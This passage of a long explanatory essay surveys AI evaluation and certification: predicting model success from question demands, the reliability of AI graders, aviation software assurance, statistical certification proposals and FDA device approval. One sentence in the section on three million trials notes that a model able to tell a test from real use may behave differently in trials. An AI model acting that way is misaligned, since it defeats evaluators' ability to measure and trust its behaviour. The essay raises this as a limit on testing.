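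The method needs answers from many models. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 most suspicious answer keys were wrong. That share fell to 97% with 57 models, 85% with 15, and 71% with 7. A benchmark's maintainers therefore need answers to individual questions from dozens of models, but most developers publish only total scores.

### Predicting answers to unseen questions

The difficulty of a new question is unknown until people have tried to answer it, so exam boards test questions on pupils in advance. For AI, researchers have tried to estimate difficulty from the question itself, which would let a company estimate whether a model can handle a task before using the model for it.

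In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) divided mathematics into 35 abilities, such as algebra and multi-step problem solving. A language model listed the abilities that each question requires, and experts checked a tenth of the lists. The researchers then estimated each ability for 41 models from the models' answers to three mathematics benchmarks.

They judged the predictions by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On unseen questions, the AUC was 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 when predicting from one benchmark to another. However, all three benchmarks consist of mathematics questions, so the predictions were only carried over to similar material. Only 19 of the 35 abilities had more than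 ten questions in every benchmark. For 14 of those 19, the estimates from different benchmarks agreed at least moderately, with correlations above 0.5.

AUC can measure how well a method ranks models on a question, or how well it predicts which questions a model will get wrong. A method given only the fact that GPT-5 is stronger than GPT-2 can do the first for any question, but not the second. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, tested the two skills separately on 11 sets of between 436 and 29,407 questions. They converted the text of every question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

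Shang and colleagues' method ranked both models and questions well within a set. When they trained it on one set and tested it on another, it could often still rank the models, but the AUC for ranking questions fell close to 0.5 in many cases. Even these results overstate the method's typical performance, because they are the 90th percentile, not the average. A company that already has a model needs the question rankings, because it wants to know which tasks the model will fail.

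### Rating what each task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; revised version in *Nature*, 2026) describes each question by what answering it requires. It introduces 18 rubrics, or rating guides, with levels from 0 to "5+" and three sample questions for each level. Eleven rubrics cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds. Five cover knowledge, from everyday life to the natural sciences. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, because both can make it harder without requiring more skill. For example, ten simple additions marked as a single question are easier to get wrong than one, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. A nineteenth figure records how hard the answer is to guess.

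As a rule of thumb, each step up in level means that a tenth as many people can answer the question. About one person in ten can answer a question at level 2, and one in a thousand at level 4. Some of the ratings do not fit this rule. Zhou and colleagues suggest a rating of level 4 in understanding other minds for the Sally–Anne test, which most five-year-olds pass. In the test, Sally looks for her marble where she left it because she doesn't know that Anne has moved it.

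GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To check these ratings, five people rated 900 items, 50 for each rubric, and settled their larger disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with the human consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 is full agreement and 0.7 counts as good. This suggests that GPT-4o applied the rubrics consistently, but all five raters had co-written the paper and knew what the rubrics meant.

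Zhou and colleagues then gave the items to 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. To estimate a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, they kept only the items on which no other demand was rated higher than natural science. They calculated the share of correct answers at each level, fitted an S-shaped curve and found the level at which the model had a 50% chance of answering correctly. For Llama 3.1 405B, this level was 4.3. The model's average score on the same items was 62%. Adding many copies of the hardest items would have lowered that average to below 40% but left the ability estimate at 4.3.

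Abilities and demands are on the same scale, so comparing them helps explain contradictory results about "reasoning". A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative, 4.3 in logical and 4.2 in inductive reasoning. A typical question in GSM8K demands levels 2, 1 and 0 respectively, and the model scored 90.5%. The harder half of OlymMATH, another mathematics benchmark, demands levels around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model scored 13.3%. Researchers could reach opposite conclusions about whether the model can reason, depending on which benchmark they used.

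Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check what the benchmarks measure. They counted a benchmark as sensitive to a demand if the average level of that demand was at least 2 and the levels varied enough. None of the 20 benchmarks measured exactly what its makers claimed. MedCalcBench, for instance, is supposed to test medical calculation, but it was sensitive only to attention, because the model has to find the right figures in a long text.

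For each model, the researchers trained a simple statistical program to predict success from each item's 19 figures. They compared it with a program that used embeddings and with a language model they had fine-tuned (trained further) to predict success from the question's text. The table shows the average AUC across the 15 models, weighted toward the more accurate ones.

| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Embeddings |
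|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The predicted probabilities were also accurate, differing from the actual success rate by an average of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. These AUCs measure how well the programs ranked questions for a single model, the ability that did not transfer in the work of Shang and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues had the advantage of training on many benchmarks at once. The demand ratings themselves probably helped, because their embedding program had the same advantage and still did no better than guessing on new benchmarks.

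The results are less encouraging for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, as most leading models now do. Between familiar tasks and new benchmarks, the AUC fell only from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model. Results for the DeepSeek models, also reasoning models, were poor too. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the drop to a shortage of very hard questions.

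That shortage also qualifies their claim that the scales do not saturate. The scale has no upper limit, but the set of questions can saturate like any other benchmark, because it stops at about level 5 and the best models still answer many questions at that level correctly. To estimate abilities above 5, the researchers had to extend the curve beyond their data, assuming that success falls to zero by level 20.

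Later papers have extended the method. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) replaces the rule of thumb with estimates of how many people in the world would answer each question correctly, although a language model helps to make the estimates. *Scales++* (2025) uses the demand ratings to pick small sets of questions that are cheaper to run. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach to what models tend to do, and *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides 28 rubrics for this purpose. Three of the researchers behind the battery also worked on the original scales. None of these papers independently replicates the predictions on current models. The group behind the scales, which calls itself the ADeLe Team, acknowledges that much more powerful models have appeared since the first version and asks other researchers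 to help build the next one.

### Models as a sample

Item response theory treats test takers as independent, but models with shared training data and common ancestors are not. Land and Bikel therefore chose 114 models whose answer patterns all had pairwise correlations below 0.8. Some pairs came close to that limit, and Land and Bikel acknowledge that they have fewer than 114 independent test takers. The effective number could be much smaller. If the models' errors had a correlation of just 0.1 with each other, an average over all 114 would be about as precise as an average over nine independent test takers (114 / (1 + 113 × 0.1) ≈ 9).

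Measurement invariance can also fail between different kinds of model. Land and Bikel found that reward models did better on preference benchmarks, and worse on factual ones, than their overall ability scores predicted.

The results can also depend on which models are tested. One team that looked for the basic abilities behind models' scores found three, another found one, and Epoch AI found two. The ADeLe Team attributes the disagreement partly to the changing population of models. Human populations change much more slowly, so psychologists can rely on the same structure for decades. As with the questionnaires, the statistics cannot detect an ability that every model of a generation has, or that none has. Land and Bikel had to drop 1,685 items, 8% of the total, because all the models except the reward models gave the same answer.

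The ADeLe Team makes the same objection to Epoch's index, that its scale depends on which models and benchmarks it includes. The objection is only partly fair, because if the formula described models perfectly, adding new ones would make the estimates more precise without shifting them systematically. Exam boards rely on this when they use shared questions to link one year's exam to the next. But the formula fits imperfectly, so if the next generation of models improved mainly at coding, coding benchmarks would look easier relative to the rest, and the estimates for older models would shift too.

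The demand scales avoid this problem because they estimate a model's ability only from its own answers. But the scales depend on which model does the rating. When Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, agreement with the human consensus fell from 0.86 to 0.74, and the predictions became moderately worse. With DeepSeek-V3, which is about as capable as GPT-4o, agreement and prediction quality stayed nearly the same.

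### The reliability of AI graders

Multiple-choice answers are easy to mark, but essays, advice and the work of AI agents are not, and evaluators increasingly leave the marking to language models. Examiners check human markers by having two of them mark the same scripts. The raw rate of agreement can mislead. If two markers each pass 90% of the scripts at random, they will agree on 82% of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

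κ = (observed agreement − agreement by chance) / (1 − agreement by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If those two markers agreed on 86% of the scripts, kappa would be only 0.22. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, also works with more than two markers and with missing marks.

Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, examined 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of this kind. He picked the papers to cover known problems, so the proportion may not hold for the whole field. He proposes a minimum alpha of 0.67 for exploratory work, 0.70 for scores that concern safety or bias, and 0.80 for scores used to decide whether to release a system.

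Caban also argues that errors multiply. If an evaluation keeps 70% of the valid signal when the tasks are written, 80% when the users are simulated and 75% when the results are graded, it keeps only 42% overall. He presents this as a heuristic, and it is best read as a warning, because "valid signal" has no agreed unit and he could not quantify the grading stage for any of the benchmarks he analysed. But he gives good examples of the separate errors. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline booking tasks. In another study, agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model simulated the customer.

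Recent AI graders do not yet agree with people as closely as people agree with each other. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people judged whether 180 replies by language models broke rules about how a model should behave, and two of them judged each reply. The human judges agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.73. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them at 0.65, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.59 and GPT-5.4 at 0.44. Caban's standard for safety scores is meant for alpha, not kappa, but if it were applied to these figures, the people would just pass and all three models would fail.

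A grader can also be consistent but biased. In *The Delegation Divide* (2026), two Claude models, Sonnet and Haiku, rated how far AI agents could take over 18,796 work tasks. When each model rated 100 of the tasks again, its two sets of ratings agreed at a kappa of 0.97 for Sonnet and 0.88 for Haiku. Agreement between the models was only 0.77, because Haiku's ratings were consistently higher. The study's main index was 51.4% with Haiku's ratings and 35.3% with Sonnet's, a gap that repeating either model's ratings alone would not have revealed.

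Zhou and colleagues used two graders, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and discarded about 12% of the items because the two did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's answer was right. When they checked 100 of the remaining marks by hand, 98 were correct. This accuracy is good, but it came partly from removing the questions that were hardest to mark, which an evaluator testing open-ended work cannot do.

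Even a 2% error rate becomes serious as a benchmark approaches saturation. If a grader wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers, a model that makes no mistakes scores 98%. A model whose ability is only 3.9 above the difficulty of the items would get the same score from a grader that makes no mistakes.

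## Aircraft software and the limits of certification by testing

Exam statistics deal with error rates of a few per cent. Software that flies an airliner has to fail far less often, and engineers worked out decades ago that they could not confirm such low rates by testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the most frequently quoted requirement for civil airliners as fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, or one in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure from a single critical system, and each aircraft has many such systems.

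### Why testing takes too long

Software does not wear out. Its faults are there from the first day, and each one waits for the input that sets it off. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, nevertheless treat software failures as random, because the outside world supplies the inputs in an unpredictable order. The two NASA researchers start with a program that fails on any given input with a constant probability p. It survives n inputs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is:

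P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A flight control system takes in about ten inputs a second, or 360,000 in a ten-hour flight. To keep P at 10⁻⁹ for the whole flight, p must be no higher than 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. With p so small and n so large, the formula is practically the same as one written in terms of time:

P = 1 − e^(−t/μ)

Here t is the length of the flight and μ is the average time to failure. Putting in 10⁻⁹ for P and 10 hours for t gives:

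μ = 10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

That is more than a million years. Running several copies at once divides the expected time to the first failure by the number of copies.

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli note that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies. Even these test times are too short for a good estimate, because a single failure may come early or late by chance.

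Testers don't have to wait for a failure, since a long run without one also puts a limit on p. If the failure rate were p, the chance of n trials in a row without a failure would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the tester makes n large enough to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The last step works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. To show that a system fails less than once in 100 trials, a tester therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure. To show a rate below 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight, the tester needs three billion flights without a failure, or 30 billion hours. This is three times the average time to failure in the table.

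Programmers normally repair faults as they find them, so one could try to predict a program's future failure rate from its improvement so far. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on 0.08% after they had removed six. By extending the trend, Butler and Finelli estimated that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required rate, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the estimates ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

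Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. The remaining faults rarely cause failures, so removing them improves the program less and less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires another long run of the repaired program.

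### What aviation does instead

Because testers cannot measure such low rates, aviation authorities also examine how a company specified, wrote and checked its software. The main standard is DO-178C, published in 2011 to replace a 1992 version. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) describes its five assurance levels, which run from E, the lowest, to A, which covers software whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident. At higher levels, a company must produce more evidence, and more of it must come from people independent of the developers.

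At level A, the company must link every requirement to code and tests. Suppose an aircraft must sound a warning if it descends below a certain height with its wheels up. Engineers turn this into a general requirement for the software, then into detailed requirements about particular readings and limits, then into lines of code. A reviewer must be able to follow the chain forwards, to check that nobody forgot the warning, and backwards, to check that every line of code serves a requirement. Code that serves no requirement counts against the company even if it works.

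This kind of evidence can reveal faults that testing would miss. A fault that appears once in a million flights will probably escape testing, but a person who compares ten lines of code with the requirement behind them may find it in an afternoon. For the same reason, DO-178C requires someone other than the author to review the evidence, and a document counts only if it shows what the company claims it shows.

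DO-330, a companion standard, covers the software tools that engineers use during certification. A company that changes such a tool must work out which earlier evidence no longer holds and produce it again. If only the tool's operating environment changes, the company must show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one.

Nobody has shown that following these procedures produces a failure rate of 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini note that the requirement for airliners leaves out software faults, so authorities accept a disciplined process in place of a failure rate that nobody can measure. Even so, Levy and Perl (2026) state in *Bounding the Black Box* that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under the standard. Their source dates from 2011, though, and the claim depends on what counts as a failure. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018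 and 2019, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The software met its requirements, and tracing code to requirements cannot reveal that a requirement is dangerous.

### Where learned software breaks the chain

A company that wants a camera system to recognise runways collects labelled pictures instead of writing rules for what a runway looks like. A training program then adjusts millions of numbers, called weights, until the network gives the right answers. The code that runs the finished network is short and easy to trace, because it mostly multiplies and adds, but the weights determine what the network recognises. An engineer cannot identify the weights that recognise a runway in the rain, or find and remove those that serve no purpose.

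A joint committee of the US standards body SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE has worked on this problem since 2019. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft standard, contrasts conventional software with machine learning. People design conventional software for other people to read, and they can trace its code to the functions it serves. In machine learning, the design comes from data, and people can neither understand it directly nor trace its details to what the aircraft needs.

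A reviewer may have no requirement to check a network's weights against, even if the network answers the same question identically every time. This is a bigger problem than randomness. Zietsman puts much of the blame on randomness because a language model may answer the same question differently each time, but developers can switch off the random choice of words, and the networks in the draft standard do not change once they are in service.

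Zietsman suggests applying aviation's discipline to the documents that govern an AI system, such as a company's standing instructions to a chatbot. Such a document would have to define success, say how people will check the results, and state when it expires. He is promoting his own framework, but the idea is sensible because evaluators can test a clear instruction more easily than a vague one. However, clear instructions do not restore the chain, because a language model may fail to follow them, whereas conventional code carries out the requirement. Evaluators can learn how often the model fails only by observing it.

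### A declared domain in place of a chain

Aviation regulators ask companies to declare a learned system's operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work and has been tested. For a runway camera, the domain might cover distance, angle of approach, light and weather. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that the domain must also provide a framework for selecting, collecting and preparing training data. For example, if the domain includes snow at dusk, the company needs training images taken in those conditions.

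The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in writing this down. EASA (2026) told a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that companies need evidence of safe performance within the declared domain, and controls on how they collect, select and label data and ensure that the data are representative. One question it suggests for applicants is what the system should not be used for. It also wants companies to watch for "data drift" after approval, where the inputs in service have moved away from those in training.

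EASA's development process for learned models is W-shaped, whereas the conventional process is a V, with requirements going down one side and checks coming up the other. According to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), developers following the W first design and validate the model, then implement it on the aircraft's hardware and verify it again there. The second round is necessary because a network that performs well on a large computer may behave differently after engineers compress it for a small one.

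EASA's detailed rules on trustworthy AI are not yet settled law. The agency proposed them in November 2025 in NPA 2025-07, which it presents as its response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. The trade publication 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* reports that the proposal covers AI that assists people or works under their supervision, but excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service.

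In June 2026 EASA followed with Proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper, a guidance document without legal force, and invited comments until August 12 (EASA, 2026). The new issue adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, and "advanced automation", in which there may be no person present during the operation.

The draft standard from SAE International and EUROCAE is narrower. Its first issue covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and does not allow the network to change in service. Companies may use it only up to assurance level C, two steps below the level for catastrophic failures. Reviewers sent about 1,800 comments on the first ballot, and the committee planned to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026. It also lists a report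 on reinforcement learning, due in mid-2027.

Level C is also about the highest level anyone has reached in practice. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that researchers have shown learned systems to be compatible with conventional assurance up to that level for selected uses, such as reading runway signs. They consider the standard methods of checking insufficient for anything more critical.

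EASA's position on large language models is still tentative. In September 2026 it listed them only as one of several emerging technologies to be discussed at a forthcoming event. A presentation by its representative in South-East Asia (Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*) seems to class them as "hybrid" AI, and 120magl reports that NPA 2025-07 excludes hybrid systems with a high impact on safety. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal blog post, reads Proposed Issue 03 as more open. On its reading, companies could use ready-made language models under strict limits on how critical the task is, but artificial general intelligence cannot yet be certified. The first issue of the joint standard would be of little help with language models, because developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning as well. A language model could therefore plausibly be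 approved to help mechanics search maintenance records, but not to fly the aircraft.

The same blog post describes a proposal under which EASA would lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued in 1993 that even a moderately dependable surgical robot could reduce the risk to patients, because human surgeons make mistakes too.

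### A network small enough to check completely

Engineers can sometimes avoid both the broken chain and the impossible test. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, worked on simplified versions of a system that warns pilots of possible collisions and advises them which way to turn or whether to climb or descend. The full system looks up its advice in a table of hundreds of gigabytes, while a modern flight computer has about half a gigabyte of memory. Neural networks can compress the table, but they get some entries wrong, and wrong advice could cause a collision.

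The researchers ran the network on every entry in the table and copied the entries it got wrong into a small second table. In flight, the system checks the second table first and runs the network only if it finds nothing there. The best networks got at least 97% of the entries right, and the second table corrected the rest. Together, the network and second table took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres, and more than ten times less for vertical ones.

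The guarantee holds only at the points in the table, not between them. The simplified horizontal version also assumes that both aircraft fly at a constant 200 feet per second, and the tables for the real systems are up to 10,000 times larger. Still, the guarantee does not depend on statistics, because the engineers had a complete list of inputs and the right answer to each.

Language models have neither. A vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments allows about 10⁴⁷ possible sequences of ten. Nobody has written down the right answer for most of the sensible ones, and many have no single right answer.

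### Three million trials

AI evaluators can run far more trials than aircraft engineers can in the same time. Suppose a company wants to show that its model gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than one in a million conversations. By the 3/p rule, it needs three million conversations without a failure. If each conversation lasts a minute and the company runs 1,000 copies of the model in parallel, the test takes about two days.

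| Failure rate to rule out | Conversations without a failure | Time with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 3 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 50 hours |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 5.7 years |

Aircraft software is just as easy to copy, so copying alone does not explain the difference. A conversation is a separate trial that a computer can start at any time, whereas a flight control system takes in a continuous stream of ten inputs a second on expensive hardware. Butler and Finelli considered a system that receives only one input a day, which testers could check in a tenth of a second. At the same target for a ten-hour mission, they calculated that testing on a single machine would take only 1.3 years to reach the expected first failure. They set such cases aside because flight control does not work that way, but many uses of AI do.

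The advantage shrinks as tasks get longer. If each trial takes an AI agent a day, 1,000 copies need more than eight years to complete three million trials. The target failure rate also has to match the scale of use. With a failure rate just under one in a million, a service that handles a billion conversations a day would still produce almost a thousand failures daily.

A model also has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. With a true failure rate of one in three million, it would complete three million trials without a failure only 37% of the time. If the company plans in advance to allow one failure, it needs about 4.7 million trials to support the same claim. After repairing a fault, the company should draw new conversations, because passing the old ones shows only that the repair worked on them. AI companies can afford new trials, which aircraft makers never could, so a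 developer can repeat the whole test whenever it updates the model.

Someone also has to judge the answers, and Butler and Finelli point out that deciding whether a program's output is correct often takes longer than producing it. No team of doctors will read three million conversations, so the company would need an automatic grader. If the grader misses half of the dangerous answers at random, a clean result supports an upper limit of two dangerous answers per million conversations instead of one. If it always misses a certain kind of mistake, a clean result supports no limit on how often that mistake occurs. This is likely when the grader is a similar model with similar gaps in its knowledge. A grader that wrongly flags 2% of good answers would also leave the company with 60,000 conversations to check by hand.

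The rule also assumes that each trial is an independent draw from the conversations the model will have in use. If the company asks 1,000 questions 3,000 times each, it learns a great deal about those questions but has only 1,000 independent pieces of evidence about new ones, so the limit for new questions is 3 in 1,000 rather than one in a million.

Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies to a program in a particular environment. The same operating system may be far more reliable at one site than at another. Testers can predict a program's reliability in use if their test cases match the inputs it will receive there, and companies have done this in realistic industrial conditions. But no one could test a program in one environment and calculate how reliable it would be in another.

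A small change in the inputs can make the result useless. Suppose the company has shown a failure rate below one in a million on the conversations it sampled. After release, 1% of conversations are of a kind it did not sample, perhaps because people have started to upload their blood test results. If the model fails on one in 100 of these, its overall failure rate is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. The company could not have discovered this by running more of the original trials.

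For a general-purpose model, such changes are normal. The developer can draw its trials from real conversations, but people had those conversations with the previous model, and a more capable one attracts new uses. Customers also connect it to new tools and give it new instructions. Attackers choose the inputs most likely to make it fail, so a failure rate averaged over ordinary use doesn't measure how often they will succeed. And if the model can tell a test from real use, it may behave differently in the trials even when the questions are representative.

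Under aviation's approach, developers would declare a domain and block inputs from outside it. This can work for a model with a narrow job, such as sorting maintenance reports, but the domain of open conversation is hard even to describe. Engineers know that distance, light and weather affect a runway camera, but there is no agreed list of the differences between conversations that matter for safety. The demand scales of Zhou and colleagues are a start, but the predictions based on them are far too coarse to support claims about failure rates of one in a million.

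### A proposal to certify AI by statistics

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, want to bring numerical limits from aviation to AI regulation. They observe that the European Union's AI Act and similar frameworks require developers to show that risk is acceptable but set no acceptable failure rate. They propose that a public authority first set a maximum failure rate and the range of input variations it applies to. The developer would then have to use statistical tests to show that the system stays within the limit.

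The first step is the better part of the proposal. Someone has to decide how many failures society will tolerate, as a government does when it sets a speed limit, and at present developers often decide this without announcing it. With a published rate and range, an outside tester could repeat the test and prove the developer wrong without access to the inside of the model. This would not satisfy everyone in aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the pilots' association ECA objects to "black box" systems whose workings people cannot understand or track.

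For the second step, Levy and Perl use a method called RoMA. It takes one input, such as a picture of a pedestrian, and creates many slightly altered versions, for example with glare or a scratched lens. For each version, it records the network's confidence in the wrong answer it rates most likely. If these values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), or can be mathematically transformed to fit one, RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often the network would choose a wrong answer. An extended version, gRoMA, averages the results over many pictures and adds a margin of error.

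RoMA assumes that values follow a bell curve, which lets it estimate failure rates far lower than anyone could observe in the same number of trials. Testers cannot check that assumption for such rare events. On a bell curve, a one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the average, but a thousand altered pictures will rarely include one more than four standard deviations out. Testing whether the values look normal therefore provides almost no evidence about the part of the curve where the rarest failures lie. Levy and Perl concede that random sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness.

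The evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from failure rates much higher than the limit proposed for the paper's main example, a car's emergency braking system. On language models given text with random typing errors, RoMA's estimates differed from an exhaustive count by at most 0.17 percentage points, when the true failure rates were about 5 to 6%. That is impressive at 5%, but the proposed limit for the braking system is 10⁻⁹ per hour, and an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large.

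The margin of error brings back the problem of Butler and Finelli in a worse form. Levy and Perl calculate it with Hoeffding's inequality, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. To get a margin d with a probability α of being wrong, a tester needs this many samples:

n = ln(1/α) / 2d²

Levy and Perl mention a limit of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence as an example but don't calculate how many pictures it would require. It would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take 73,000 years at a million pictures a second. Counting failures directly would take far fewer trials, since 4.6 billion without a failure would support the same claim. Levy and Perl acknowledge that their inequality is very conservative and treat this as a burden on developers of safe systems, but at this limit it would prevent anyone from passing.

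The braking example has two further weaknesses. The limit is a rate per hour, while RoMA produces a rate per altered picture, and Levy and Perl do not explain how to convert one into the other. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour. The method also samples only pictures that the network already classifies correctly, so missing a pedestrian in a clear, unaltered picture would not count as a failure. Levy and Perl call the example a proof of concept and report neither a measured failure rate nor the number of pictures tested.

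They acknowledge that the certificate covers only the declared variations and lapses if conditions in service move outside them. For a braking system, a monitor in the car could detect unfamiliar conditions and switch to a cautious fallback. For language models, they admit that the bell curve often fails to fit when the variations are typing errors. One of their remedies is to test a kind of variation that it usually fits, such as replacing words with synonyms. The developer would then hold a valid certificate for changes of wording, but it would not cover the typing errors that users still make.

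## Medical devices and approval for an intended use

A certificate for a car's braking, of the kind Levy and Perl propose, would be valid only under the declared conditions. Medical regulators limit every approval in a similar way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges whether a device is safe and effective for the purpose and patients its maker specifies. It has authorised AI-based devices on these terms since 1995. It is much harder to apply this approach to a language model that will discuss any illness with anyone.

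### One device, from the laboratory to the clinic

LumineticsCore, first sold as IDx-DR, is a program that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at a doctor's practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the program recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in a year. In 2018 it became the first device the FDA allowed to make such a decision without a doctor interpreting the pictures.

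The maker must first define the device's intended use, meaning its purpose or function. *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), an FDA briefing for the agency's advisers, distinguishes this from the indications for use, which name the patients and medical conditions. The FDA infers the intended use from the maker's claims, the product's design and how the maker distributes it. LumineticsCore was for adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and it worked with one model of camera. Its maker did not have to show that it could find glaucoma in the same photographs, and could not claim that it did. The operational design domain in aviation similarly restricts operating conditions, but an intended use also covers who uses the device and for what purpose.

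In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, Aboy and Minssen describe how medical devices are usually tested, with bench tests, performance standards and clinical studies before sale and data from real use afterwards. For software like this, a bench test can be as simple as running the program on stored photographs and checking that it rejects blurred ones. This costs little, but it cannot show whether busy staff will take usable photographs.

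*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures. Specialists at a separate reading centre graded more detailed photographs and scans of the same eyes, and their grades served as the reference standard, the accepted source of correct answers.

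The researchers had set two targets in advance. Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, had to exceed 85% and was 87.2%. Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, had to exceed 82.5% and was 90.7%. The separate reading centre and the fixed targets matter because Abràmoff founded the company that makes the device. The study measured agreement with specialists, but not whether fewer patients went blind.

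### What a positive result is worth

A patient who tests positive wants to know the chance of being ill, which is neither the sensitivity nor the specificity. That chance, the positive predictive value, also depends on prevalence, the share of the tested people who have the disease:

chance of illness after a positive result = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

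Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. A hospital clinic uses it on 10,000 people, 10% of whom have the disease, and a screening programme uses it on 10,000 people, 1% of whom have the disease.

| | Hospital clinic | Screening programme |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 1,000 | 100 |
| Correct positive results | 900 | 90 |
| False positive results | 450 | 495 |
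| Share of positive results that are correct | 67% | 15% |

With the same device, two thirds of positive results are correct in the clinic, but only about one in seven are correct in the programme. The programme might still be worthwhile if a positive result leads to a cheap, safe second test, but not if it leads to surgery. A maker who wants to move a device from hospitals to home use therefore needs new evidence, even if the code stays the same.

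Sensitivity and specificity can also change with the setting. Advanced disease is usually easier to see than early disease, so a device tested mainly on hospital patients may miss more cases in the general population.

AI evaluators can use this arithmetic unchanged. Suppose a monitor that flags dangerous conversations also has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. On a benchmark where half of the conversations are dangerous, about 95% of its alarms are correct. If only one real conversation in 10,000 is dangerous, a million conversations produce 90 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 500 is correct. An evaluator who reports only the benchmark result omits this second figure, which the monitoring staff need most.

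### Devices with and without a predecessor

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. The lowest-risk devices are generally exempt from review before sale. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show that the device is safe and effective independently of any other product.

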